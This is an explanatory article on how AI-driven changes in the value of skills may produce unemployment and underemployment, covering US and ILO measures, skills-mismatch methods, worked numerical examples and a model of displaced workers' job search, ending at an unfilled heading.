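# Underemployment and unemployment when AI changes the value of skills

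## What unemployment and underemployment mean, and how skills lose value

People are unemployed if they have no paid work, are available for it and are looking for it. They are underemployed if their work gives them fewer hours than they want or requires less skill than they have. New technology can cause either by changing what employers will pay for a skill. People have long worried about this, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended the worry to office work, because current systems can read documents, draft letters and assess cases, which earlier software mostly could not.

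In this invented example, a woman has handled claims for an American insurer for eighteen years. She reads each file, checks it against the policy, works out what the company owes and writes to the customer. She earns $32 an hour for a 40-hour week, or $1,280 a week. The insurer then buys an AI system that does most of the reading, checking and drafting. The company keeps two out of ten clerks to review the results, and she loses her job.

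Six months later she may have no job and be sending out applications. She may instead have a job in another office at her old hourly rate, but for 22 hours a week when she asked for 40, which pays $704 a week. Or she may be working full time at a hotel reception desk for $19 an hour, or $760 a week, and using none of her knowledge of insurance. The part-time job pays 45 percent less than her old job and the hotel job pays 41 percent less, but she is unemployed only if she has no job at all.

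### What the terms cover

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, which sets out the rules for the main US household survey, defines unemployed people as those who did no paid work in the survey week, were available for work and made at least one active effort to find a job in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled do not need to have searched. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the week counts as employed. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect whether someone is counted as unemployed.

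Hours-based underemployment means having a job but wanting, and being available for, more hours than it offers. The international standard, the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work* (2023), uses the term "time-related underemployment". The nearest US category is involuntary part-time work, which is part-time work that people take because they cannot get full-time work or hours. The claims handler's 22-hour week fits both. If she had wanted only 22 hours, for example to look after a parent, it would fit neither.

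Skills-based underemployment is working in a job that needs less education, skill or experience than the worker has, as she does at the hotel. Her move there is an occupational downgrading, in which a displaced worker (someone who lost a job through a closure, a layoff or the abolition of the post) moves into an occupation that pays less or uses less skill. Skills-based and hours-based underemployment can overlap, since she could also be on the hotel desk for 22 hours a week. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians counts hours-based underemployment among the main measures of unused labour, but mentions skills mismatch only as a further dimension.

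Lower pay alone is not underemployment. If the insurer had kept her in the same job but cut her pay to $24 an hour because many more people could now do the work, she would be poorer but still working full time and using her skills.

She might also leave the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed. She could do this by retiring early, or by giving up the search because she thinks nobody will hire her, which makes her a "discouraged worker" in the US statistics. Retraining can have the same effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count taking a course as an active job search, so a displaced worker who enrols and stops applying is no longer classed as unemployed. If many displaced workers do this, the unemployment rate can fall before any of them has found work.

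In older writing, "underemployment" also refers to staff whom a firm keeps on the payroll with too little to do, and to an economy running below full employment. Neither sense is meant here.

### How AI changes the value of a skill

Employers pay for a skill when it is useful to them and hard to find. AI can do a task outright, so employers no longer need to pay a person for it. It can help less skilled people do the task, so the skill is still useful but no longer scarce. Or it can make the people who still do the task more productive, which may raise their pay. One system can have all three effects in the same office.

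Office skills were fairly safe from earlier software because programmers had to write out every rule it followed. Experienced claims handlers could not write out rules for much of what they do, such as noticing that an account of an accident is inconsistent. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI overcomes this limit because it learns from examples, as people do.

Whether pay rises or falls then depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson compare American accounting clerks and inventory clerks over roughly four decades of computerisation. Both groups did routine work that software could take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their numbers grew by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson's explanation is that accounting software removed the easy parts of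 the job, filing and simple arithmetic, and left reconciliation and problem-solving, which fewer people can do. In their account, scanners and stock systems removed the hard parts of the inventory clerk's job and left counting and shelving, which nearly anyone can do.

The research paper *Expertise* (2025) models automation as changing who is qualified for a job as well as how much work there is to do. It tests this on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018, judging how expert each task was by how specialised a vocabulary its description needed. Where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall.

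These are averages for occupations, so they don't show what happened to individuals. The 39 percent rise applies to people who were accounting clerks at the end of the period. It leaves out someone who lost that job in 1995 and went to work in a shop, so an occupation can appear to do well while many of its former members are underemployed. The data also come from an era of conventional software, and extending the pattern to AI is a prediction.

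AI can affect workers in the same profession differently. Autor and Thompson expect it to remove routine coding from senior software engineers' work and leave the design work that pays best. They expect lower starting pay for juniors, whose marketable skill was routine coding, though possibly more people in the field. In medicine, AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, if licensing rules let the nurses take on the work. Gains from working alongside AI may also not last. In chess, teams of humans and machines beat either alone for only a short time before machines did better without human help.

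### Why demand decides whether jobs go

A worker who becomes twice as productive may end up with more work or none. Which happens depends largely on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. Economists measure this as the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent.

If labour is the only cost, the firm passes on all its savings, and AI halves the labour in each unit, the price also halves. Employment is labour per unit times units sold, so sales must double to keep it steady, which requires a price elasticity of demand of 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by 41 percent and employment falls by 29 percent. If it is 1.5, sales nearly triple and employment rises by 41 percent. In general, if each unit still needs a share *a* of the old labour and the elasticity is *ε*, employment changes by a factor of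 *a*^(1−*ε*). These assumptions lower the elasticity needed to keep employment steady. Where wages make up only 60 percent of the price, halving the labour cuts the price by just 30 percent, but sales must still double, so the elasticity has to be about 1.9.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, uses the supermarket checkout as an example of fixed demand. Four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers, and the kiosks create no work for the other three. Insurance claims are probably similar, since people do not have more accidents when claims are cheaper to process. Software, health care and education may be different, and Tawil quotes Autor's view that demand for them "appears almost limitless". Tawil is more doubtful about law, where halving the price of legal services might not make firms twice as willing to sue.

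The number of tasks in a job also affects whether AI eliminates it. If a job consists of one task, automating that task eliminates the job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, treats the number of tasks and demand as the two main variables, and argues that trucking and warehousing are more worrying than most people think. Estimates of AI exposure, which measure how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, do not by themselves forecast job losses, because they leave out demand.

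Radiology is the usual example. Around 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in short supply. Radiologists read scans, but they also check them against the patient's history, judge their urgency and sign the report. An ageing population caused part of the extra demand, so the case does not show that AI created the work.

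### General and specific skills

General skills are worth about the same to many employers. Specific skills are worth more in one occupation or firm than elsewhere, and workers lose that extra value when they leave. The hotel pays the claims handler $19 an hour for clear writing, punctuality and patience with angry people. The insurer used to pay her $13 more for her knowledge of policies and claims rules, and of the company's own files and procedures.

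If the insurer had gone bankrupt, she could have taken most of that knowledge to a competitor and lost only what was specific to that firm. AI is harder on her because competitors can buy the same system, so her occupation's skills lose value everywhere at about the same time. The jobs most similar to her old one, where she would naturally look, are becoming scarcer too. She is therefore likely to end up in a lesser job even when there are plenty of vacancies, though how long she holds out for a better one also depends on her savings and benefits.

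About 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job specialities that did not exist in 1940. But Autor and Thompson point out that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has just become obsolete, and that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers.

### What policy has to decide

Most safety nets start when a job ends and stop when another begins. Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, wrote in September 2026 that US unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of the wages of workers who lose their jobs. Some part-time workers can keep part of their benefit, but the claims handler loses hers when she takes the full-time hotel job. An employment service that judges itself by how many clients find work will count her as a success, just as if she had found another claims job at $32.

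Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* discusses unemployment insurance alongside the earned income tax credit, which the US government uses to top up low earnings. The credit depends on how low a household's earnings are, regardless of how far they have fallen. The policy question is whether help for displaced workers should end when they start their first new job or depend on what kind of job it is. Continuing help after that would use money that could go to people with no wage, and some of it would reward workers for moves they would have made anyway.

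### Three positions

Which danger to prepare for depends partly on what one expects AI to do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs and leave between 10 and 20 percent of the labour force unemployed, Chicago Booth Review reports. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, describes the larger fear in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* as a world with far less work for humans. People who hold this view think joblessness is the danger to prepare for. They can point to AI's quick progress on realistic work. By March 2026, Tawil notes, expert judges rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than professionals on 83 percent of a set of workplace tasks. Their more distinctive argument is that earlier machines usually affected one sector and left neighbouring work for people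 to move into, whereas AI is reaching many fields at once. The weak point in their case is the assumption that AI will eliminate a job if it can do the job's tasks, which the example of the radiologists shows can be wrong.

Others expect AI to make jobs worse more than they expect it to eliminate them. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a theory from Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI is squeezing wages without reducing the number of jobs. Brookings' *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force* predicts that many workers will have to take low-wage work, and proposes wage insurance, a temporary payment covering part of the gap between old and new pay. Economists seem more confident about pay than about joblessness. In a panel described in Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure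 What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, more than half agreed that AI would hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers in advanced countries over ten years, and 13 percent disagreed. However, pay can fall without anyone changing jobs. One of the undecided, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, suggested that displaced high-skilled workers may take jobs from low-skilled ones. In that case, AI would also harm people who never worked near it, such as someone who would otherwise have been hired at a hotel desk.

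The remaining camp thinks that ordinary adjustment will absorb most of the change. Its reasons are that firms are slow to reorganise, most jobs combine tasks that are hard to separate, and earlier forecasts of mass unemployment failed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Anthropic's Peter McCrory as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". McCrory and Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, disagree less than the headline implies, because McCrory was describing the data up to July 2026 and Amodei the next five years. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also finds no "jobs apocalypse" so far, but allows that AI may be reducing demand for young white-collar workers in ways that national totals do not show. Ordinary adjustment can still hurt people. According to Tawil, many who expect AI to spread slowly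 accept that occupations such as customer service will shrink significantly within fifteen years. The people who leave those occupations will face the same choices as the claims handler.

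## How underemployment is counted

Governments learn about underemployment mainly by asking households, because nobody has to report that their hours are too short or their job too simple. In the US, interviewers for the Current Population Survey contact about 60,000 eligible households a month and ask what each person aged 16 or over did during one week, generally the calendar week that contains the 12th. Statisticians then classify each person as either employed, unemployed or outside the labour force.

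Statisticians first identify who is employed. The employed include anyone who did at least an hour of paid work, ran a business, put in at least 15 unpaid hours in a family firm, or was away from a job because of illness, holiday, bad weather or a strike. Statisticians look at job search and availability only for everyone else.

International standards count anyone who works at least one hour in a week as employed, because they give work priority over job search. Suppose a man teaches a one-hour piano lesson on Monday and spends the rest of the week applying for office jobs. He is both working and looking for work, but he can be counted in only one group, so he counts as employed. A cut-off of ten hours would be arbitrary and would leave out some of the labour that goes into national output. Under the one-hour rule, the unemployment rate counts only people with no work at all, so it does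 not change when a firm cuts someone's hours from 40 a week to two.

### From U-3 to U-6

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six rates each month. U-3 is the official unemployment rate and U-6 is the broadest:

U-3 = unemployed ÷ labour force

U-6 = (unemployed + marginally attached + involuntary part-timers) ÷ (labour force + marginally attached)

Marginally attached people have no job but want one, are available for work, and have looked in the past twelve months but not in the past four weeks. They are outside the labour force, so statisticians add them to both the numerator and the denominator of the underemployment rate. Involuntary part-timers are already in the labour force, so statisticians add them only to the numerator.

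In a hypothetical labour force of 1,000 people, 40 are unemployed and 30 are involuntary part-timers. Another 10 people outside it are marginally attached. U-3 is 40/1,000, or 4.0 percent, and U-6 is 80/1,010, or 7.9 percent.

The real American figures are close to these. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official unemployment rate, U-3, was 4.1 percent in October 2026. Adding discouraged workers raised the rate to 4.4 percent, adding everyone else who was marginally attached raised it to 5.1 percent, and adding involuntary part-timers raised it to 7.9 percent. Most of the gap between the official rate and the broadest one comes from people who have jobs.

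The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a U-3 of 4.0 percent for November, with 6.9 million people unemployed, 4.5 million in involuntary part-time work and 1.5 million marginally attached. Those counts work out to a U-6 of about 7.5 percent, down from 8.7 percent a year earlier. Calculated Risk (2025), an economics blog, puts the record high for U-6 at 22.9 percent, in April 2020, and the record low at 6.6 percent, in December 2022.

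U-6 still leaves out many people who want a job or more hours. Of the 5.5 million people outside the labour force who said in November that they wanted a job, it includes only the 1.5 million who are marginally attached. The other four million had not looked for work in the past year or could not start a job, and none of the six rates includes them. Involuntary part-timers must want full-time work, which in the US means 35 hours or more a week, so someone who works 22 hours and would like 30 does not qualify. Statisticians also add up the hours from all of a person's jobs. In October 2026 about 2.2 million Americans held two part-time jobs, and those whose combined hours reached 35 count as full-time.

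### Two routes into involuntary part-time work

Some people work part-time involuntarily because their employer cut their hours, and others because they can find only part-time work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separate figures for the two groups, and for displaced workers the split matters more than the total. In October 2026, 3.25 million people were working short hours because business was slack, and 1.27 million could find only part-time work. The claims handler whose new job is 22 hours a week belongs to the second group.

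The larger group mostly follows the business cycle. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reports that involuntary part-time work fell by 8 percent in November 2026 and by 19 percent over the year. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, explains in it that employers were giving existing staff more hours, which is faster and cheaper than hiring. Such a fall is good news for shop workers on short shifts, but it has little bearing on whether people who lost office jobs are getting full weeks elsewhere.

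The number of people who could find only part-time work barely changed between August and October 2026. It was lower than in January, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number of involuntary part-time workers decreased by 453,000 in January 2026* (2026) put it at 1.4 million. The national figures therefore show no sign that this group grew during 2026, though a fall among other workers could hide a rise among former office workers.

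Monthly changes also need to be read with caution. Involuntary part-time work rose by 339,000 in October and fell by 384,000 in November, and no economic event in those weeks would explain both changes. Because the survey is a sample, the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a one-month change in total employment as statistically significant only if it reaches about 650,000. If 100,000 displaced clerks had moved into part-time jobs in October, no one could have identified them from the total.

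Counts from different years are also hard to compare because the bureau adopts new population estimates every January without revising the earlier months (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). The published labour force shrank by about a million in the year to November 2026, while an experimental series that corrects for the new estimates shows it growing by 337,000. This is a reason to trust the rates more than the counts. However, the difference is less than 1 percent of the labour force, so it can explain very little of the 19 percent fall in involuntary part-time work.

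### The international measures

The International Labour Organization (ILO) counts people as being in time-related underemployment if they want more hours, are available to work them, and work fewer hours across all their jobs than a threshold set by each country. They do not have to want full-time work. The claims handler who works 22 hours and wants 30 qualifies as long as 22 is below the threshold.

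The ILO's wider group of people without work is the "potential labour force". It consists of people who looked for a job but could not have started one, and people who want a job and are available but have not looked. Unlike the American definition of marginal attachment, it does not require a search in the past year. The ILO builds four rates from these groups:

LU1 = unemployed ÷ labour force

LU2 = (unemployed + time-related underemployed) ÷ labour force

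LU3 = (unemployed + potential labour force) ÷ (labour force + potential labour force)

LU4 = (unemployed + time-related underemployed + potential labour force) ÷ (labour force + potential labour force)

For the 1,000 people above, LU1 is 4.0 percent, LU2 is 7.0 percent, LU3 is 5.0 percent and LU4 is 7.9 percent, if the same people meet these measures' slightly different definitions. LU4 is the closest international equivalent of U-6.

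Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes a rate much like LU4 and calls it labour market slack. In 2024 it was between 11 and 12 percent in the EU, about twice the unemployment rate. The ratio in the US is similar, so in both places roughly half of the people included in the wider definition are officially unemployed.

The ILO's main annual report last gave a full worldwide breakdown for 2019. It estimated that 188 million people were unemployed, 165 million had too few hours and about 120 million were in the potential labour force, which together came to 13 percent. The ILO's more recent reports emphasise a "jobs gap", projected at 408 million people for 2026, 186 million of them unemployed. The jobs gap covers only people without a job, so it leaves out those who have a job but too few hours. This is a serious omission in poorer countries, where few people can afford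 to be jobless and a shortage of work mostly means short or irregular hours.

### Counting hours instead of people

All of these rates count heads. A part-timer who wants two more hours adds as much to LU2 as one who wants twenty, and as much as someone with no work at all. The economists David Bell and David Blanchflower proposed an index that counts hours instead. It also subtracts the hours that other workers would like to give up:

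index = (*U* × *h* + *M* − *L*) ÷ (*U* × *h* + *H*)

Here *U* is the number of unemployed people, *h* is the average working week of people with jobs, *M* is the total extra hours workers want, *L* is the total hours workers want to cut, and *H* is the total hours worked. The formula assumes that each unemployed person wants to work an average week. If *M* and *L* are equal, they cancel out and the index equals the unemployment rate.

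In the group of 1,000, suppose that the 960 people with jobs work 36 hours on average. The 30 involuntary part-timers work 26 hours each and want 40, so *M* is 420. Suppose also that 60 full-timers would each give up five hours and the pay for them, so *L* is 300. The 40 unemployed people would supply 36 hours each, or 1,440 in total. The index is (1,440 + 420 − 300) ÷ (1,000 × 36), or 4.3 percent.

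The British labour force survey includes questions about how many more or fewer hours people want to work at their current rate of pay, so an underemployment index can be calculated for the UK. In *The lack of wage growth and the falling NAIRU* (2018), Bell and Blanchflower found that this index was below the unemployment rate before 2008, because workers as a whole wanted to shed more hours than they wanted to gain. Between 2001 and 2017, the number of hours people wanted to shed changed little, while the number of extra hours they wanted rose a great deal. Bell and Blanchflower argue that this helps to explain why British wages grew slowly even after unemployment returned to its old level.

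The index is useful to central banks because it measures an economy's spare labour well, but it is less suited to measuring hardship. If a consultant wants Fridays off, those unwanted hours offset some of the extra hours a cleaner wants, even though the two cannot trade hours. Researchers also cannot calculate the index from the main American survey, because its interviewers do not ask people how many hours they want to work.

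### Judging whether a job uses a worker's skills

Researchers have used three methods to decide whether a job needs less than the worker can offer: expert ratings of jobs, the usual education of the people who do them, and workers' own reports. These methods often classify the same person differently.

In the expert-rating method, specialists study an occupation and decide what education it requires. The ILO uses a coarse version that assigns a level of schooling to each broad occupational group: higher education for managers, professionals and technicians, secondary schooling for clerks and service workers, and primary schooling for people in elementary jobs. The method applies the same rule to everyone, but it ignores differences between jobs with the same title, and the ratings go out of date as the work changes. It also classifies a graduate who works as an insurance clerk as overqualified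 before she has suffered any loss.

The second method, which needs no experts, counts workers as overeducated if their years of schooling are more than one standard deviation above the average for their occupation. This benchmark can change when the workforce changes, even if the work stays the same. Suppose a job is done only by people with 12 years of schooling and graduates with 16. If one worker in ten is a graduate, the average is 12.4 years, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the cut-off is 13.6, so every graduate counts as overeducated. If half are graduates, the average is 14, the standard deviation is 2 and the cut-off is 16, so no graduate does. This is a flaw in a measure of displacement, because if many graduates move down into an occupation, they could stop being counted as underemployed.

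Workers' own reports come closest to describing their actual jobs. In the 2023 round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, interviewers asked workers what qualification someone would need to get their type of job today. Based on the answers, 23 percent of workers across the participating OECD countries were classed as overqualified. Some people overrate themselves, and the answers also depend on how the question is worded. An employer may require a degree to reduce the number of applicants even when the work doesn't need one. A graduate in such a job would not count as overqualified under the OECD's question, even though she hardly uses her degree.

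In practice all three methods mostly compare years of schooling or qualifications, but the claims handler's most valuable asset was her eighteen years of experience. If she left school with a diploma and the hotel job requires one, all three methods classify her as well matched.

### The New York Fed's series for graduates

The best-known American series on skills-based underemployment comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree and goes back to 1990. The bank counts graduates as underemployed if their job typically does not require a degree.

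Its economists decide which jobs those are using O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. People who do each job, and for some occupations outside specialists, fill in a questionnaire on the education a new hire would need. If at least half of them answer a bachelor's degree or more, the economists count the occupation as a college job. They then match that list to the occupations that graduates report in household surveys. The method combines expert ratings with workers' reports and classifies whole occupations, so a rise from 49 to 51 percent in the share of respondents who think a degree is necessary would turn every job in an occupation into a college job.

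The New York Fed put underemployment among recent graduates, meaning the share in non-college jobs, at 42.5 percent in the last quarter of 2025, the highest since 2020. It put their unemployment rate at about 5.7 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, unemployment had fallen to 5.2 percent while underemployment was the same, at 42.5 percent, according to the bank's figures as reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) by the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

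The underemployment rate is the share of employed graduates whose jobs do not usually need a degree. Of every 100 recent American graduates in the labour force in the third quarter of 2026, about 5 were unemployed, 40 were in jobs that do not usually need a degree and 55 were in jobs that do. They were nearly eight times as likely to be underemployed as unemployed.

Whether those 40 are in trouble is disputed. One objection is that many non-college jobs are good. Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz, the New York Fed economists behind the series, found in *Underemployment in the Early Careers of College Graduates following the Great Recession* that relatively few underemployed graduates were in low-skilled service jobs such as serving coffee. Many had fairly well-paid work that required some knowledge and skill, and many moved to better jobs within a few years.

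Another objection is that the rate has nearly always been high, so a figure above 40 percent is not evidence of a recent problem. Abel and Deitz found that it climbed after the Great Recession to levels last reached in the early 1990s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that the rate has risen slightly over three years but was higher as recently as 2017.

Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates*, criticizes more alarming figures from a 2024 study by the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute. The study found that 52 percent of new graduates were underemployed and that 45 percent still were ten years later, but it covered only people who stopped at a bachelor's degree. About 38 percent of American graduates earn a further degree, including doctors and lawyers. If none of them were underemployed, the ten-year figure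 for all graduates would be 0.62 × 45, or about 28 percent. Some people with master's degrees are surely underemployed, so the true figure should be higher. The New York Fed, which includes people with further degrees, put underemployment at 42 percent for recent graduates in June 2026 and 34 percent for graduates of all working ages.

Wildavsky's correction is right, but if about a third of graduates of all ages are in jobs that do not need a degree, underemployment is not just a stage that young people pass through, even if many do. The Strada study found that recent graduates in college-level jobs earned about 88 percent more than people with only a high-school diploma, while underemployed graduates earned about 25 percent more. The New York Fed's split between "good non-college jobs" and "low-wage jobs" would help show how many of these graduates are badly off, but the bank stopped updating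 it in 2023.

The level of the series is therefore a poor guide to how many graduates are suffering, since it depends on the 50 percent rule and counts well-paid technicians along with baristas. Changes in the level are more informative because the rule stays the same each quarter. The recent changes are small, and we need other evidence to tell whether AI contributed to them.

The series has a more basic limit for displaced workers. Its headline figure excludes anyone over 27, and the series excludes people without a degree at any age. It may also miss the change when a graduate who handled claims at the insurer moves to the hotel. If most people in claims handling think a degree is unnecessary, the series counts her as underemployed in both jobs, even though she now earns $13 an hour less.

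### A measure based on pay

The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, an American research group, uses pay to measure underemployment, which avoids the problem of judging skills. Its "True Rate of Unemployment" is the share of the labour force that has no job, wants full-time work but does not have it, or earns less than a living wage. The institute sets that wage at about $25,000 a year before tax and adjusts it for inflation. The rate was 24.3 percent in April 2025, when U-3 was 4.2 percent.

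The name is misleading, since most of the people in that 24.3 percent have jobs. The institute measures the share of the labour force that lacks a full-time job at a tolerable wage. This is useful because it includes full-time workers on $11 an hour, whom every official rate treats as fully employed.

A fixed threshold is much worse at finding people who have moved to worse jobs. The claims handler's hotel job pays about $39,500 a year, well above the $25,000 threshold, so the institute would not count her as underemployed. A worker whose pay falls 25 percent drops below the threshold only if the old job paid less than about $33,300. Most office workers who move to worse jobs will still earn more than $25,000, so the rate will not include them.

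### Fifty lost jobs in a workforce of 1,000

Suppose that AI removes the jobs of 50 full-time office workers among the 1,000. Five of them stay jobless and keep looking for work. Ten find part-time jobs of 26 hours a week but want 40. The other 35 take full-time jobs at 25 percent less pay. Nobody else's situation changes.

There are now 45 unemployed people and 40 involuntary part-timers. U-3 is 45/1,000 and U-6 is 95/1,010. The other rates follow from the same formulas.

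| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| U-3 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| ILO's LU2 (adds time-related underemployment) | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| U-6 | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Bell and Blanchflower index | 4.3% | 5.2% |

The 35 workers who took lower-paid jobs do not add to any of these increases. If all 50 workers had found full-time jobs at 25 percent less pay, none of the four rates would have changed. U-3 would have more than doubled, to 9.0 percent, if all 50 had stayed jobless.

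The 35 workers with new full-time jobs, who are missing from the count, account for about half of all the lost pay if each of the 50 used to earn $1,000 a week. They lose $250 each, or $8,750 a week in total. The five jobless workers lose $5,000 between them, and the ten part-timers, at their old hourly rate, lose $3,500. In the American labour force of 170.5 million, 35 in every 1,000 would be about 6 million people.

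Average pay would not reveal them either. If everyone earned about the same beforehand, 35 pay cuts of 25 percent would lower the average for the 955 people with jobs by about 0.9 percent. American hourly earnings grew by 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026. Growth of 2.1 percent instead would look like a mild slowdown, which economists could explain in many other ways.

Skills-based measures might count some of the 35 as underemployed, depending on their schooling and on how experts rate their old and new occupations. But these measures would classify each person by the current job alone, so a graduate who has just dropped from underwriting to reception work would look the same as one who has worked in reception since leaving college.

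### What would show the loss

Every measure so far describes people at one moment. Downgrading is a change over time, so detecting it requires records that follow the same person from the old job to the new one.

The Current Population Survey can follow the same workers over time only to a limited extent. Interviewers visit an address for four months, skip it for eight, and return for four more, but they do not follow people who move away, and displaced workers often move. Every second year, they also ask people who lost jobs in the previous three years about their old and new work. This supplement is the closest thing to an official American count of downgrading. It relies on people's memories of jobs they may have lost up to three years earlier, and its sample of displaced workers is small.

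Administrative records are larger and more accurate. American employers report each worker's earnings to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and researchers can link those reports over many years. Most states don't collect hours or occupation. The claims handler's records would show $16,640 a quarter at the insurer, then either $9,880 at the hotel or $9,152 in the 22-hour office job. A researcher would see a large loss either way, but could not tell whether she lacked hours or had moved to work that does not use her skills.

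Recording hours would separate those cases, because hourly pay is $19 at the hotel and $32 in the part-time job. Pay and hours together would still not distinguish a worker who moved to a lesser occupation from one who kept the same occupation at a lower wage. If the insurer had kept the claims handler and cut her to $24 an hour, her record would show a full week and a fall in hourly pay, just as it does with the hotel job. The record would also need her occupation to show that she was still using what she knew.

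Washington State collects hours with its earnings reports, and Alaska collects occupations. German social security records link daily pay to occupation over whole careers and show whether a job is full-time or part-time, but not the exact hours. For most of the US, a researcher who wants earnings, hours and occupation for the same displaced worker has to combine surveys with state records, and usually still lacks one of the three.

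## Models of why displaced workers take lesser jobs

Better records could show where displaced workers end up, but explaining why so many take lesser jobs requires a model of the choices they face. In the simplest model, one worker chooses between taking a worse job now and staying out of work to look for a better one.

### What waiting costs

A hypothetical American bookkeeper earned $1,000 a week until her employer abolished her job. A shop will hire her at once for $700 a week. If she declines, she can draw $400 a week in unemployment benefits while she looks for another bookkeeping job at $1,000. Suppose she cannot search while she works and wants the highest total income over the next 100 weeks.

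The shop job brings in $70,000. If the search takes 30 weeks, she collects $12,000 in benefit and then $70,000 in pay, so waiting leaves her $12,000 better off. If it takes 60 weeks, she gets $24,000 and then $40,000, and would have done better in the shop. Each week of searching costs her $600, the gap between a bookkeeper's pay and the benefit, and she breaks even at 50 weeks. In general:

break-even search = *T* × (*w* − *f*) ÷ (*w* − *b*)

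Here *T* is the number of weeks she looks ahead, *w* is the pay she is waiting for, *f* is the pay in the fallback job and *b* is the benefit.

| Benefit | Bookkeeping pay | Waiting pays if the search lasts under |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $1,000 | 50 weeks |
| none | $1,000 | 30 weeks |
| $400 | $800, after AI cuts it | 25 weeks |
| none | $800, after AI cuts it | 12.5 weeks |

The third row adds AI's effect on pay to an ordinary job loss. If bookkeeping pay falls by one fifth, the longest search worth making is half as long. AI probably also makes the search take longer, because many bookkeepers will be looking for fewer jobs at the same time.

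The same calculation gives her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will accept an offer. If she expects to search for 30 weeks, waiting is worth $82,000, or $820 a week, so she refuses the shop job. Once AI has cut bookkeeping pay to $800 a week, waiting is worth only $680 a week, so she accepts it.

A displaced worker may not know that pay has fallen. If she expects a 40-week search to end in a $1,000 job, she estimates that waiting is worth $76,000 and keeps searching. If the job she finds pays $800, she ends the 100 weeks with $64,000, $6,000 less than the shop would have paid her. Her old salary is her best guide to what she can earn, but it is out of date after a technological change.

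Most of what the example leaves out favours taking the shop job. If she could look for bookkeeping work just as well while working there, she would have no reason to wait, since the shop pays $700 a week and benefits pay $400. Benefits also run out. If hers stop after 26 weeks, the break-even search falls from 50 weeks to about 40. Skills fade too, and if each week out of work takes $4 off the weekly pay she can eventually get, that alone cuts the break-even search from 50 weeks to 35. Only a longer horizon favours waiting. The example stops at 100 weeks, but someone who expects to stay in her next job for ten years can gain from a much longer search than someone close to retirement.

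### Savings, credit and benefits

Besides total income, she has to consider how to pay the rent while she searches. If she spends $600 a week, the benefit leaves her $200 short each week, and a 30-week search takes $6,000 of savings. With $2,000 in the bank, she runs out of money after ten weeks and takes the shop job, even though waiting would have earned her $12,000 more. Without the benefit, she would need $18,000 for the same search.

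The economist J. Carter Braxton builds this into a larger model in a dissertation chapter written with Bledi Taska, which Braxton (2020) published in *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics*. An unemployed worker in it chooses which occupation *k* to apply to by finding the largest value of:

*p*(*k*) × *W*(*k*) + (1 − *p*(*k*)) × *U*

*p*(*k*) is the chance of getting the job, *W*(*k*) is what having it is worth to the worker, and *U* is what another spell of unemployment is worth to her. While she is out of work, she lives on the benefit, her savings and other help, such as money from relatives or extra hours worked by her spouse. Workers in the model are risk averse, so losing $100 hurts more when they have little left. Savings and benefits both raise *U*, so a worker who has them can risk applying for a better job that is harder to get, while a worker without them applies where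 she is more likely to be hired.

Credit can partly substitute for savings. Another chapter of the dissertation finds that unemployed Americans keep considerable access to credit. Those with room to borrow do so after losing a job, while those already at their limit default or cut their debts. So borrowing lengthens the job search mostly for people whose finances were sound before they lost their jobs.

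Where no unemployment insurance exists, a worker without savings cannot afford to wait for a better job, however good the one she might find in two months. She sells food on the street or works a few hours for a cousin, and a labour force survey counts her as employed. People who are openly unemployed in such a country tend to have families who can support them. AI could therefore destroy many office jobs there with little effect on the unemployment rate. A freelance bookkeeper in the US is in much the same position, because ordinary unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover the self-employed.

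### When the old occupation asks for new skills

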